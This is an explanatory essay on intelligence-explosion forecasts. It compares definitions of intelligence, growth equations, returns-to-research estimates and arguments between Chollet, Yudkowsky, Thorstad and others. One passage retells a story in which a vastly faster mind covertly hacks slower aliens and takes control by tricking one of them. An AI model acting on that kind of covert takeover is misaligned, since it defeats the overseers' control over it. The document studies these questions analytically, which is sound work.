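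Benthall argues that a system can't improve the accuracy of its calculations, its speed or its starting probabilities without limit by modifying itself. Its calculations can at best be exact, and its software can't run faster than the hardware allows. Its starting probabilities are by definition what it believed before it saw any data, so it has no basis for improving them. Only data have no upper limit, and the system has to get them from the outside world. Benthall calls this "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion, but thinks it makes one less likely.

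The argument is strongest for an ideal reasoner, which already gets everything it can from its data. Real systems are far from ideal, so they may be able to improve their calculations enormously before reaching a limit. Their starting points can also improve. Training on sorted lists and similar sequences improved the starting points of Jiang and colleagues' models, although human researchers chose the sequences.

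The journalist Timothy Lee writes in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* that "Computing power is fungible; knowledge is not." A company can use the same chips to design rockets or to study French literature, but knowing French literature won't help it design rockets. He adds that much valuable knowledge is missing from public data because it is in the heads and private databases of people in particular jobs. Lee borrows this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because they could never gather all the scattered knowledge that an economy uses.

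Lee infers that no single AI system will be best at everything. Rocket companies know the most about rockets, so the best AI for designing rockets will probably come from them or their partners. This seems plausible as long as the companies keep their knowledge to themselves. If many companies gave the same AI system access to their files, it could combine knowledge that no single person or firm has, and Hayek's problem would be less serious. Some abilities also carry over between subjects more than Lee's example suggests. For instance, language models trained on text also compress images and audio well.

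In late 2023 Lee expected AI performance on many tasks to plateau near human level, because the systems would reach the frontier of human knowledge. A student who has mastered physics from 20 textbooks doesn't become superhuman by reading 180 more, since they mostly repeat the same material. More text of the same kind may not help AI systems for the same reason. But students who reach the frontier can also do research, and AI systems have now done research in mathematics. Lee's prediction has held up poorly where a computer can check the answer, and better in the open-ended work on which Epoch's employees still outperform the models.

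Lee expects new inventions to still require slow trial and error, as when Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light-bulb filament. Lee put this objection to Bostrom, who replied that a more intelligent designer could avoid much of the testing. If one molecular structure will work only after precise measurements, the designer can look for another that will work whatever the exact values are, much as Lego bricks fit together without measuring. This is a serious answer because it shows how intelligence can reduce the number of tests needed as well as the number wasted. How often such designs exist is unclear and probably varies a lot between technologies.

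### How much one observation can teach

Yudkowsky makes the case for very efficient learning in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average person is about as intelligent as a gifted person in ours, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The message lasts about a month and a half and contains 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photo. The world's scientists spend ten years on it before a second message arrives.

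The messages turn out to be successive frames of something like a video from another universe. The scientists work out most of that universe's physics from a handful of frames. Much later they conclude that the aliens sending the messages aren't very bright, find out how to reach the aliens' version of the internet, and take control. The story lasts half a billion years for the humans but three days for the aliens, who never notice.

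Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the available evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame. It might not prefer the theory to Newton's, but it would seriously consider it.

Yudkowsky accepts that what anyone can learn from data is limited. On average, one bit of data can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. The same arithmetic applied in the blood tests, where ten well-chosen bits were enough to pick out one sample from 1,024. But Yudkowsky objects when people hear that a limit exists and assume it must be close to what humans already achieve. This objection applies to Benthall and Luuk, who show that limits exist but not that people are near them.

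The scientists in the story need an enormous amount of thinking and a large stock of prior mathematics to learn so much from so little data. They also need new observations. After years of study, they still have two theories of the first message and can't choose between them by argument. The first 128 bits of the second message settle the question, and the third message forces a major revision of the winning theory. Even the takeover depends on a physical step, when the humans trick an alien into mixing some chemicals.

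The falling apple has the same problem, because Newton's and Einstein's predictions for it near the Earth's surface differ by about one part in a billion. Over a fall of one meter, that is about a billionth of a meter, perhaps a million times smaller than the width of a single pixel in the webcam's view. A superintelligence watching the apple could think of general relativity and be drawn to its elegant mathematics, but the video couldn't confirm the theory. That would require a different observation, such as the slow drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't fully explain.

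An efficient learner might not have to make new observations itself. Astronomers had measured the drift in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein explained it, and today's archives of telescope images, genome sequences and particle collisions are far larger than anything available then. Such a learner could probably make many discoveries from existing records before it needed a new experiment. Nobody knows how many, and the answer is likely to differ greatly between astronomy, where huge surveys are already public, and the study of a new drug that no patient has taken.

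## How the definition changes the growth curve

A machine that learns at a constant pace knows more every year. Its intelligence rises steadily if intelligence means acquired knowledge, but stays the same if it means the pace of learning. So two forecasters could agree about everything the machine will be able to do in 2040 and still draw different curves of its intelligence.

### Ability and its rate of increase

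Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018) argue in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* that intelligence is the rate at which a system's problem-solving ability rises, rather than the ability itself. They write $S(t)$ for the system's total score at time $t$ on tests of general problem solving, assuming for the sake of discussion that such tests are possible. They call $S$ problem-solving ability and its rate of increase, $S'(t)$, learning ability. A system whose score rises from 100 to 110 in a year has an $S'$ of about 10 points a year.

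They then describe four kinds of system.

| Kind of system | Ability, $S$ | Intelligence, $S'$ | Their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Constant | Zero | Traditional computer programs |
| Leveling off | Approaches an upper limit | Shrinks toward zero | Most machine-learning algorithms |
| Growing steadily | Rises without limit | Positive and constant | Many projects in artificial general intelligence, including their own |
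| Growing exponentially | Rises exponentially | Rises exponentially | None |

Suppose a fixed program always scores 100, while a steadily growing system starts at zero and gains 10 points a year. The fixed program is more capable for the first ten years, although its intelligence, measured as points gained per year, is zero. After a century the growing system scores 1,000, and its intelligence is still 10. Wang, Liu and Dougherty expect real systems to follow this pattern, with machines far exceeding people in total problem-solving ability while learning in much the same way as people do. They also expect people to go on understanding in principle how such a machine works, because human designers will have specified how it learns.

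IQ tests measure what people can already do, but they may still indicate how fast people learn. An eight-year-old who does as well as an average ten-year-old has an IQ of 125 on the traditional formula, which divides mental age by actual age and multiplies by 100. If all children start from about the same point, a child who is ahead at eight must have learned faster. This inference fails for AI systems because their starting points differ enormously.

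Under this definition, a machine able to solve every problem would have no intelligence, since its score could not rise. Wang, Liu and Dougherty could accept this, because they contrast intelligence with computation, in which a system already has all the knowledge and resources that a problem requires. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang argues that a good working definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research and simple, and that researchers will weigh these requirements differently. $S'$ is simple, and exact once the tests exist, but it departs from ordinary usage here, since most people would call a machine that can solve every problem extremely intelligent.

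$S'$ also differs from learning efficiency because it measures progress per year rather than per example. If engineers move a learning program to a chip that runs twice as fast and supply examples twice as quickly, $S'$ doubles even though the program learns no more from each example.

### Doubts about exponential learning ability

Wang, Liu and Dougherty doubt that anyone can build a system whose ability and intelligence both grow exponentially. They point out that the exponential trends cited as evidence for a coming singularity never describe a single system that improved itself.

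That objection still holds for single systems, but an intelligence explosion doesn't have to happen within a single system. In Good's argument, each machine designs the next. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that a group of laboratories can amplify its own progress even if no member could do so alone. Suppose that each unit of improvement at a laboratory leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.5 units at a rival that builds on the published results. If a laboratory works alone, its gains shrink from 1 unit to 0.7 to 0.49. If two such laboratories learn from each other, one unit of improvement at each leads to 1.2 units at each in the next round, and the gains grow.

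They also doubt that a system could find better ways to learn by trying many designs and keeping the best, which they argue would take too much time and computing power and would be risky. Evolution improved animal minds this way, but slowly, and a bad change usually killed the animal. AI companies now do something similar at a price they can afford. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A failed experiment wastes money, but the company still has its best model. The cost of searching for better designs may limit how fast learning ability grows, but it hasn't stopped companies from searching.

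Wang, Liu and Dougherty are more convincing when they reject the idea that giving a machine access to its own source code would transform it. Programmers have been able to write self-modifying programs in languages such as Lisp for decades, and no intelligence explosion has followed.

Most fundamentally, Wang, Liu and Dougherty doubt whether there are many levels of intelligence above the human one. They distinguish gaining more knowledge and skills, which can always continue, from acquiring a better way of thinking. They hypothesize that the upper limit for ways of thinking is not much higher than the human level. In their view, people confuse the two when they make the common argument that since humans are far above mice, something else could be far above humans.

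They may be right about ways of thinking, but their own measure is a rate, which can rise without a new way of thinking. A system that learned exactly as a person does, but ran and received experience 100 times as fast, would have 100 times a person's $S'$. Copies that shared what they learned could raise it further. Learning methods can also improve. For example, training on sorted lists and similar sequences nearly halved the English text that some small models needed. None of this shows that $S'$ can grow exponentially for long, but a limit on how well a mind can be designed would not by itself stop $S'$ from rising far above the human level.

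### Three growth equations

A simple model shows what each kind of growth assumes. Its numbers are only an illustration. Let $K$ be a system's stock of knowledge, which starts at 1, and suppose that the system gets the same amount of experience and computing time every year. How much it gains each year then depends only on how much it learns from that experience. $K$ might grow in any of these ways:

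$$\frac{dK}{dt} = 0.5 \qquad\quad \frac{dK}{dt} = 0.5K \qquad\quad \frac{dK}{dt} = 0.5K^2$$

The solutions are $K = 1 + 0.5t$, $K = e^{0.5t}$ and $K = 1/(1 - 0.5t)$.

| Yearly gain | $K$ after 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.95 | 6 |
| $0.5K$ | 1.6 | 2.6 | 148 |
| $0.5K^2$ | 2 | 20 | No finite value |

With a constant gain of 0.5, knowledge doesn't help with learning. A system that knows a thousand facts learns no more from a textbook than one that knows ten. Lenat held the opposite view, that machines learned slowly because they knew so little.

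With a gain of $0.5K$, a system that knows twice as much learns twice as much from the same experience, while with a gain of $0.5K^2$ it learns four times as much. For the squared gain, knowledge would have to help in more than one way. For example, a chemist who knew twice as much might get twice as much out of each paper and also choose papers that were twice as useful.

The solution to the squared equation becomes infinite at the end of the second year. No real quantity becomes infinite, so any system that followed this equation must stop following it before then. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model that extrapolated this kind of growth predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at about 11 billion.

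Thorstad also explains that people who predict an intelligence explosion usually have something like the squared equation in mind because exponential growth can be slow. A quantity growing at 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even one that doubles every two years takes 20. In one of Bostrom's models, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

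Even people who define intelligence by learning can disagree about these curves. On Wang, Liu and Dougherty's measure, a system whose knowledge $K$ grows by $0.5K$ a year becomes exponentially more intelligent. Chollet counts prior knowledge against a system. Dividing the yearly gain by $K$ is a crude way to do the same, and it gives 0.5 every year, so the system's intelligence stays constant. By this second measure, a system with a constant yearly gain becomes less intelligent over time, because it gains the same amount from a growing stock of knowledge. Chollet's actual formula penalizes a system less, since it counts only the prior knowledge relevant to each task.

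### Diminishing returns

The equations so far assume that new knowledge never becomes harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same problem as human researchers, because the remaining discoveries are hard for anyone to make.

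If the effort needed for each new unit of knowledge rises in proportion to $K$, every yearly gain must be divided by $K$. The explosive $0.5K^2$ becomes $0.5K$, so $K$ reaches 148 after ten years instead of becoming infinite after two. The exponential $0.5K$ becomes a constant 0.5, and $K$ reaches only 6 after ten years. The constant 0.5 becomes $0.5/K$, and $K$ reaches 3.3. Growth can therefore follow any of these curves, depending on how much knowledge helps with learning and how much harder learning becomes.

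Cunningham and colleagues turn this balance into a general test using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. If a 1 percent increase in $K$ raises the yearly gain by more than 1 percent, the growth rate keeps rising. If it raises the gain by exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential. If it raises the gain by less, the growth rate falls, although $K$ can keep rising.

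For AI research, they apply the test to algorithmic efficiency, $A$, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls. Better algorithms can affect later progress directly, by making further improvements easier or harder to find. They also make AI systems more capable, and those systems can then help with the research. With $\dot{A}$ for the rate of improvement and $C$ for AI capability, progress accelerates by itself if

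$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Suppose the direct effect is 0.3, a 1 percent rise in $A$ makes AI systems 0.5 percent more capable, and a 1 percent rise in capability speeds up research by 0.8 percent. The total is $0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, so a burst of progress fades. If AI systems became twice as useful to researchers, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that today's feedback is below the threshold but rising.

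In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He compares the answer to $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in a nuclear reactor. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, $k$ was 1.0006. The reaction doubled only every two minutes because it depended on a small share of neutrons that arrived late. If $k$ had been 1.0006 without those late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

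Delay matters for AI too, because an improvement can help with later research only after developers have built it into a new system. Burtsev calculates the effect for a case where each gain leads to 1.5 times as much further gain, net of the rising difficulty of research, and a new system takes six months to develop. The extra progress then can't double faster than about every ten months, no matter how many researchers and chips developers add. Burtsev also shows that if research within one approach has a ceiling, self-amplification must end before progress reaches it. A new approach could raise the ceiling and let amplification start again.

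### The effect of units

Whether a curve looks explosive depends partly on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the exponential system's growth is a straight line, while the squared system's curve still rises to infinity. But the squared system's growth becomes a straight line if we plot $1 - 1/K$, which rises by 0.5 a year and reaches 1 after two years. The date on which a system will pass a particular exam or design a working drug doesn't depend on the scale, so forecasts of such achievements are easier to compare.

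Wang, Liu and Dougherty's categories also depend on the scoring scale. If test designers changed the scoring so that each additional point on the old scale doubled the new score, a system that had grown steadily on the old scale would grow exponentially on the new one. Its intelligence would no longer be constant, though the machine had not changed. Wang, Liu and Dougherty therefore need a reason to prefer one scale over another to support their claim that a steadily growing system never becomes more intelligent.

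Thorstad makes a strong case against measuring intelligence by hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in 50 years, which hardly anyone believes. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modeling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly at best.

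For chess and Go, however, the line is straight partly because the survey used Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about 100 times as much. If a program's rating rises steadily, the ratio of its score to a fixed opponent's therefore grows exponentially. Thorstad invites believers in an explosion to name a measure that grows this way, and they could name this ratio.

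But Thorstad also asks proponents of an intelligence explosion to show that their measure can support their conclusions. A chess program that scores a million times as many points as its opponent isn't a million times better at designing chess programs, and it has no special power over the world. Finding a scale on which progress is exponential is much easier than showing that a thousandfold increase on that scale would let a machine do what an intelligence explosion is supposed to make possible.

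Some conclusions don't depend on the scale used to measure capability, including whether algorithmic progress accelerates itself. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with an exponential version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, and estimate that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises capability by about 6.5 percent. On a more compressed scale that figure might be 0.65 percent, but each percent of capability would then speed up research ten times as much. The product of the two elasticities, on which the acceleration depends, would be the same.

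### Whether intelligence fits on one scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to drawing the curve at all. Exponential growth requires a quantity, and they argue that intelligence isn't one. They define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and no single correct way to list or weight them. Equally reasonable formulas will therefore give the same system very different scores.

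They apply this to crystallized and fluid intelligence, and say that any weighting of the two is arbitrary. Suppose a system's knowledge score doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, while its reasoning score rises from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and 5. An evaluator who adds the two scores gets 2, 4, 7, 12 and 21, which looks like the start of an explosion. Another evaluator might use the lower score, on the grounds that no amount of knowledge is much use without good reasoning, and get 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is a straight line.

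The argument against a single curve for intelligence is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out every comparison. If one system does better than another on every task anyone cares about, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Forecasters can also track one specific ability, as Chalmers did when he replaced intelligence with a capacity for creating better systems.

However, growth in one ability may not carry over to others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI systems improve algorithms, from broad capability, which affects the wider economy. Narrow capability could accelerate while broad capability doesn't, for instance because data on other kinds of work is scarce. In an extreme example, they let capability equal the smaller of $A$ and $T$, multiplied by $T$, where $T$ is the computing power used for training. If $T$ stays at 100, raising $A$ from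 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing. Two forecasters could then both be right if one reported an explosion in algorithms and the other reported that AI systems had stopped improving.

### Two feedback loops

Even people who reject a single scale of intelligence can ask which processes would make AI systems improve themselves. *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes two. It first defines crystallized and fluid intelligence for machines. Crystallized intelligence is a system's knowledge, meaning the stored data relevant to a task, including its trained network and any files it can use. Fluid intelligence is its capacity for thought, meaning the computing power it can use on the task and the algorithms that determine how it uses that power.

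Crystallized intelligence is then the performance a system reaches with very little thought, such as a single pass through a neural network. Fluid intelligence is the improvement from using its full capacity for thought. If a model solves 40 percent of a set of problems immediately and 70 percent after long reasoning, its crystallized intelligence on those problems is 40 percent and its fluid intelligence is 30 percentage points.

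These definitions are easy to test, but fluid intelligence defined this way can fall as a system improves. Suppose developers train the model on its own successful reasoning, and it now solves 65 percent of the problems immediately and 75 percent after long reasoning. Both results have improved, but the difference between them, its fluid intelligence, has dropped from 30 to 10. A forecaster would have to keep adding harder problems to stop the measure from shrinking.

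In what Cotton-Barratt calls the knowledge production loop, a system thinks or acts, records what it finds, and learns from the record, which helps it find more. AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, worked this way. Its developers first trained its networks on games by human experts so that it could quickly identify promising moves. It used this ability to guide a search through possible continuations, played against itself, and learned from the results, which improved its next search.

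In March 2025, when Cotton-Barratt wrote, language models could not yet produce new knowledge that was very useful by the standards of human civilization. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that they now can, at least in mathematics. They could make a lot of progress by building on the knowledge they produce, even without better reasoning algorithms, especially where new knowledge doesn't depend on slow experiments. Cotton-Barratt thinks it plausible that this loop alone could transform the world.

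In the other process, the fluid intelligence enhancement loop, a system improves the algorithms it thinks with. This is closer to the traditional idea of an intelligence explosion. Cotton-Barratt expects that a system would often need many rounds of producing knowledge to find one such improvement.

In the simple model, producing knowledge raises $K$, while a better algorithm raises the coefficient 0.5. If an improvement after five years raises that coefficient to 1, the system with a constant yearly gain reaches 8.5 after ten years instead of 6. The exponential system reaches about 1,800 instead of 148, because the better algorithm applies to a large and growing stock of knowledge. The effect of a better algorithm therefore depends on how strongly existing knowledge helps with learning.

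### Rival criteria for recursive self-improvement

People disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun partly because they use the term differently. In a research note, two researchers at the evaluation group METR, who also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe several usages. Some people apply the term to any feedback from AI capability to AI progress. Others apply it only when the feedback makes growth faster than exponential, or only when AI development no longer needs people. The two researchers prefer to ask whether there is "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress even if the supply of human labor, computing power and other outside inputs stops growing.

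Sunehag looks at work instead of speed. A system has positive recursive gain if it helps build a successor that needs less work to make the next improvement of similar size, or that can make a bigger improvement on the same budget. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains over successive generations. The gains can't continue forever if the improvements stay the same size. If the first improvement takes 1,000 computing steps and each generation saves at least one step, there can be at most 999 reductions. After that, further gains require larger improvements.

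An imaginary laboratory shows how much these criteria can differ. Each improvement doubles algorithmic efficiency, and each new AI system takes over more of the research. Each improvement therefore takes half as much work from researchers as the last, but twice as much total computation, because the problems get harder and the agents try more ideas. The laboratory always has 10,000 researcher-hours and 10 million chip-hours a month, and people and machines can work in parallel.

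| Improvement | Researcher-hours | Chip-hours | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 2 million | 5 |
| 3 | 25,000 | 4 million | 2.5 |
| 4 | 12,500 | 8 million | 1.25 |
| 5 | 6,250 | 16 million | 1.6 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 32 million | 3.2 |

There is feedback throughout, so this meets the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement, but it never meets the one that requires AI to work without people. For the first four improvements, progress accelerates even though the staff and the number of chips stay fixed, so it also meets the definition used by METR's researchers. From the fifth improvement on, the chips become the bottleneck and progress slows down.

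Each improvement takes less human effort and more computation than the last. By Sunehag's criterion, the systems are therefore getting better at improving their successors if we count only researcher-hours, but worse if we count only chip-hours. He recommends counting the two separately for this reason.

The laboratory could speed up again by buying more chips. If investors paid for them regardless of what the AI systems could do, the acceleration would depend on outside money and would not be self-sustaining. But if better AI systems brought in the revenue that paid for the chips, Cunningham and colleagues would include the purchase in a larger, economic feedback loop, and it could count as part of the system's self-improvement.

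## What takeoff forecasts assume about intelligence

People who predict or reject a fast takeoff rarely say which quantity they expect to grow. Thorstad, a critic, describes the prediction as machines quickly becoming "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than their creators. This requires a quantity that can be ten or a hundred times as large in a machine as in a person. Stored knowledge meets that requirement, but hardly anyone calls its growth an intelligence explosion. A small language model can already store at least 16 times as many bits as Landauer thought a person remembers. Learning efficiency might also differ that much, but nobody can compute Chollet's score for it. Most recent mathematical forecasts instead track the computing power that developers need to reach a given capability.

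One way to check such an argument is to replace its quantity with another and see whether the conclusion still follows.

### Chollet's case against an explosion, and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2017, two years before proposing to define intelligence as learning efficiency, Chollet published the essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, and that people who expect an explosion wrongly imagine a "brain in jar" that engineers could improve without limit. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it comes wired for hands and a moving head. Children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptional IQs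 today don't take over the world.

In Chollet's view, most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions. He thought that civilization may produce a superhuman AI but that no individual could, and he expected no individual AI to produce one better than itself. He accepted that civilization improves itself, but argued that when one part of a system speeds up, other parts hold it back. As science grows, for example, researchers spend longer in training and specialize more narrowly. He thought progress had been roughly linear and would stay that way.

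Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats random guessing across all possible problems, as proof that general intelligence can't exist. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains only a small and orderly subset of those problems. His example is a rule for predicting coin tosses that dates from the 18th century. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

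$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives tails a probability of 1/6. A program that always predicts heads with a probability of 0.73 will do slightly better on a coin with exactly that bias, but the rule can learn any bias. A person also notices when heads and tails alternate. The rule therefore handles a wider range of real situations than the program, and a person handles a wider range than the rule, though none of them works in every conceivable universe.

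Yudkowsky thought the octopus and the wild children showed only that a learner needs some experience. Taking three days to master an octopus's body would hardly slow an AI down. He also denied that we can infer much about what machines could do from the range of human ability, because all human brains share nearly the same design. Someone who reasoned this way from the cleverest chimpanzee would have concluded that nobody could walk on the Moon. On the power of groups, he pointed to Kasparov's win against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters.

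Yudkowsky pointed to the growth of the world economy as evidence against linear progress. He broadly agreed that science hadn't sped up in recent decades, but blamed human institutions for this. He also accepted that bottlenecks matter, and guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, progress might speed up only 50 times.

The two men were mostly arguing about skill, meaning what a mind can do in its surroundings. Chollet's conclusion changes a good deal under his own later definition. A child who grows up in the wild lacks experience, but may have been born able to learn as efficiently as any other child. Culture therefore limits what a learner achieves, but does not obviously limit how efficiently it could learn. In *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, a clip from a later interview, Chollet objects that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies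 on an implicit definition of intelligence, but his 2017 essay also relied on one.

If intelligence means knowledge, the essay's argument is stronger, because a culture takes generations to build up its knowledge. But a machine can start with a copy of that knowledge. Language models were trained on much of what civilization has written down, so they aren't in the position of a child in the wild. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends less on the definition, because he cares about the gap between what people and machines can do and invites anyone who dislikes the word "intelligence" to call that gap something else. His evidence is narrower than his conclusion because it relies heavily on AlphaGo Zero's success at Go, a game with fixed rules.

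### Drexler's separation of learning from competence

In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) pointed out that people use "intelligent" in two ways. We call a child intelligent because the child can learn, even if they can't do much yet. We also call an expert intelligent because the expert can solve hard problems, and we would still do so if they could no longer learn. *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, a short restatement of the argument, gives the example of anterograde amnesia, in which people can't form new memories but may keep their expertise.

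Learning and acting always go together in healthy people, but developers usually separate them in machines by training a model, testing it, and then releasing it with fixed weights. Drexler therefore expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each performing a task within a limited time and budget. A translation system, for instance, might need superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives to translate well, but it needn't have plans of its own or change with use.

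This picture still allows a fast takeoff. Drexler regards AI research as a collection of fairly narrow technical tasks, and by 2018 automated systems could already design some neural networks better than humans could. As services take over more of these tasks, including the development of new services, the whole technology improves faster, even if no system ever rewrites itself.

An audience member asked whether a system that combined general learning with universal competence would be more useful than one with only one of them. Drexler doubted that training one system on everything made sense, because he couldn't see what single reward would teach it organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control a tennis-playing robot. Language models have since weakened this objection, because the single task of predicting text teaches them a good deal of chemistry and Greek, though not how to control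 a robot. But companies still release these models with fixed weights, much as Drexler described.

Whether such a service counts as intelligent, and how much, depends on the definition. If intelligence means knowledge or skill, a translation system with fixed weights could be superintelligent. If it means learning efficiency, the system has little intelligence beyond its ability to learn from its input, and most of the intelligence belongs to the company's training process, including the people who run it. A forecaster who tracks learning efficiency in released products could therefore see almost no growth even as the products became far more competent.

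### A third kind of efficiency

The most detailed forecasts cover what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed the same. Progress would then have to come from software, which includes algorithms, code and training data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software because a better model can start doing research almost immediately, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. Its 22 authors include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

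These forecasts usually track algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues also use in their test for acceleration. They note that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 by 2026, which means efficiency rose by the same factor.

Algorithmic efficiency differs from Chollet's efficiency, because his formula counts information but not computation. The diffusion models described earlier learned more from repeated text than ordinary models did, but needed much more computation. They were an improvement for a company with little text and plenty of chips, but could count as a step backward on the measure used in takeoff models. Algorithmic efficiency also differs from knowledge, since a company that trains the same model with half the computation has doubled its efficiency without adding to what the model has learned.

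Forecasters convert the efficiency of running AI systems into an amount of research labor. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. AI agents in one set of tests produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that allowed up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that future expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems. If developers doubled the efficiency of running them, the same chips could support twice as many AI researchers.

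### The returns parameter

Whether this feedback speeds up or fades depends on a quantity called the returns to research effort, or $r$. If doubling the research input doubles software efficiency, $r$ is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, $r$ is 2. Chan and colleagues start with an equation from the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is software quality and $E$ is the amount of research labor. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra researchers help. It is below 1 if they get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

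Once AI systems do all the research, the amount of labor is proportional to software quality, so $E = kA$. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Here $c$ is a constant. As software improves, the growth rate rises if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and falls if $\lambda$ is smaller. Since $r = \lambda/\beta$, the threshold is $r = 1$.

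The table below shows how long successive doublings of software quality would take if the first took 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace. For simplicity, $\beta$ is 1.

| Returns, $r$ | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 10 months | 29 months | 11 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 11 days | 1.5 years |

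Software quality improves about a thousandfold in every row, so even returns below 1 allow a lot of progress. The rows differ in whether each doubling takes more or less time than the one before.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated $r$ for three areas of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent interval for language models runs from about 1.07 to 3.2, while the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both extend below 1. Averaging the three areas, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

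That calculation assumes that $r$ stays constant and that nothing else slows progress. The estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips. Some of the gains credited to software may have depended on those chips, which would make the estimates too high. Counting papers also leaves out useful ideas from neighboring fields, such as the part of the transformer's design that came from computer vision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews earlier estimates for software research and concludes that $r$ might be high enough for explosive growth, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

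### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so millions of extra researchers might spend much of their time waiting for chips. Ho and Whitfill also estimated $r$ from OpenAI's own growth. In their figures, algorithmic efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1 a year, spending on computing at 1.3 and staff at 0.85 (these are continuous rates, so 1.1 means roughly tripling each year). They weight computing's contribution to research at two-thirds and staff's at one-third, which gives an $r$ of about 0.96.

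If the number of AI researchers grows while the computing power for experiments stays fixed, only the third of the effect that comes from labor remains. This divides every estimate of $r$ by three. Even an estimate of 1.9 falls to about 0.6, and progress slows down.

The result depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula in which thought is a poor substitute for experiments. With one common setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. That rules out growth to infinity, but a year of progress would still take only about 12 days.

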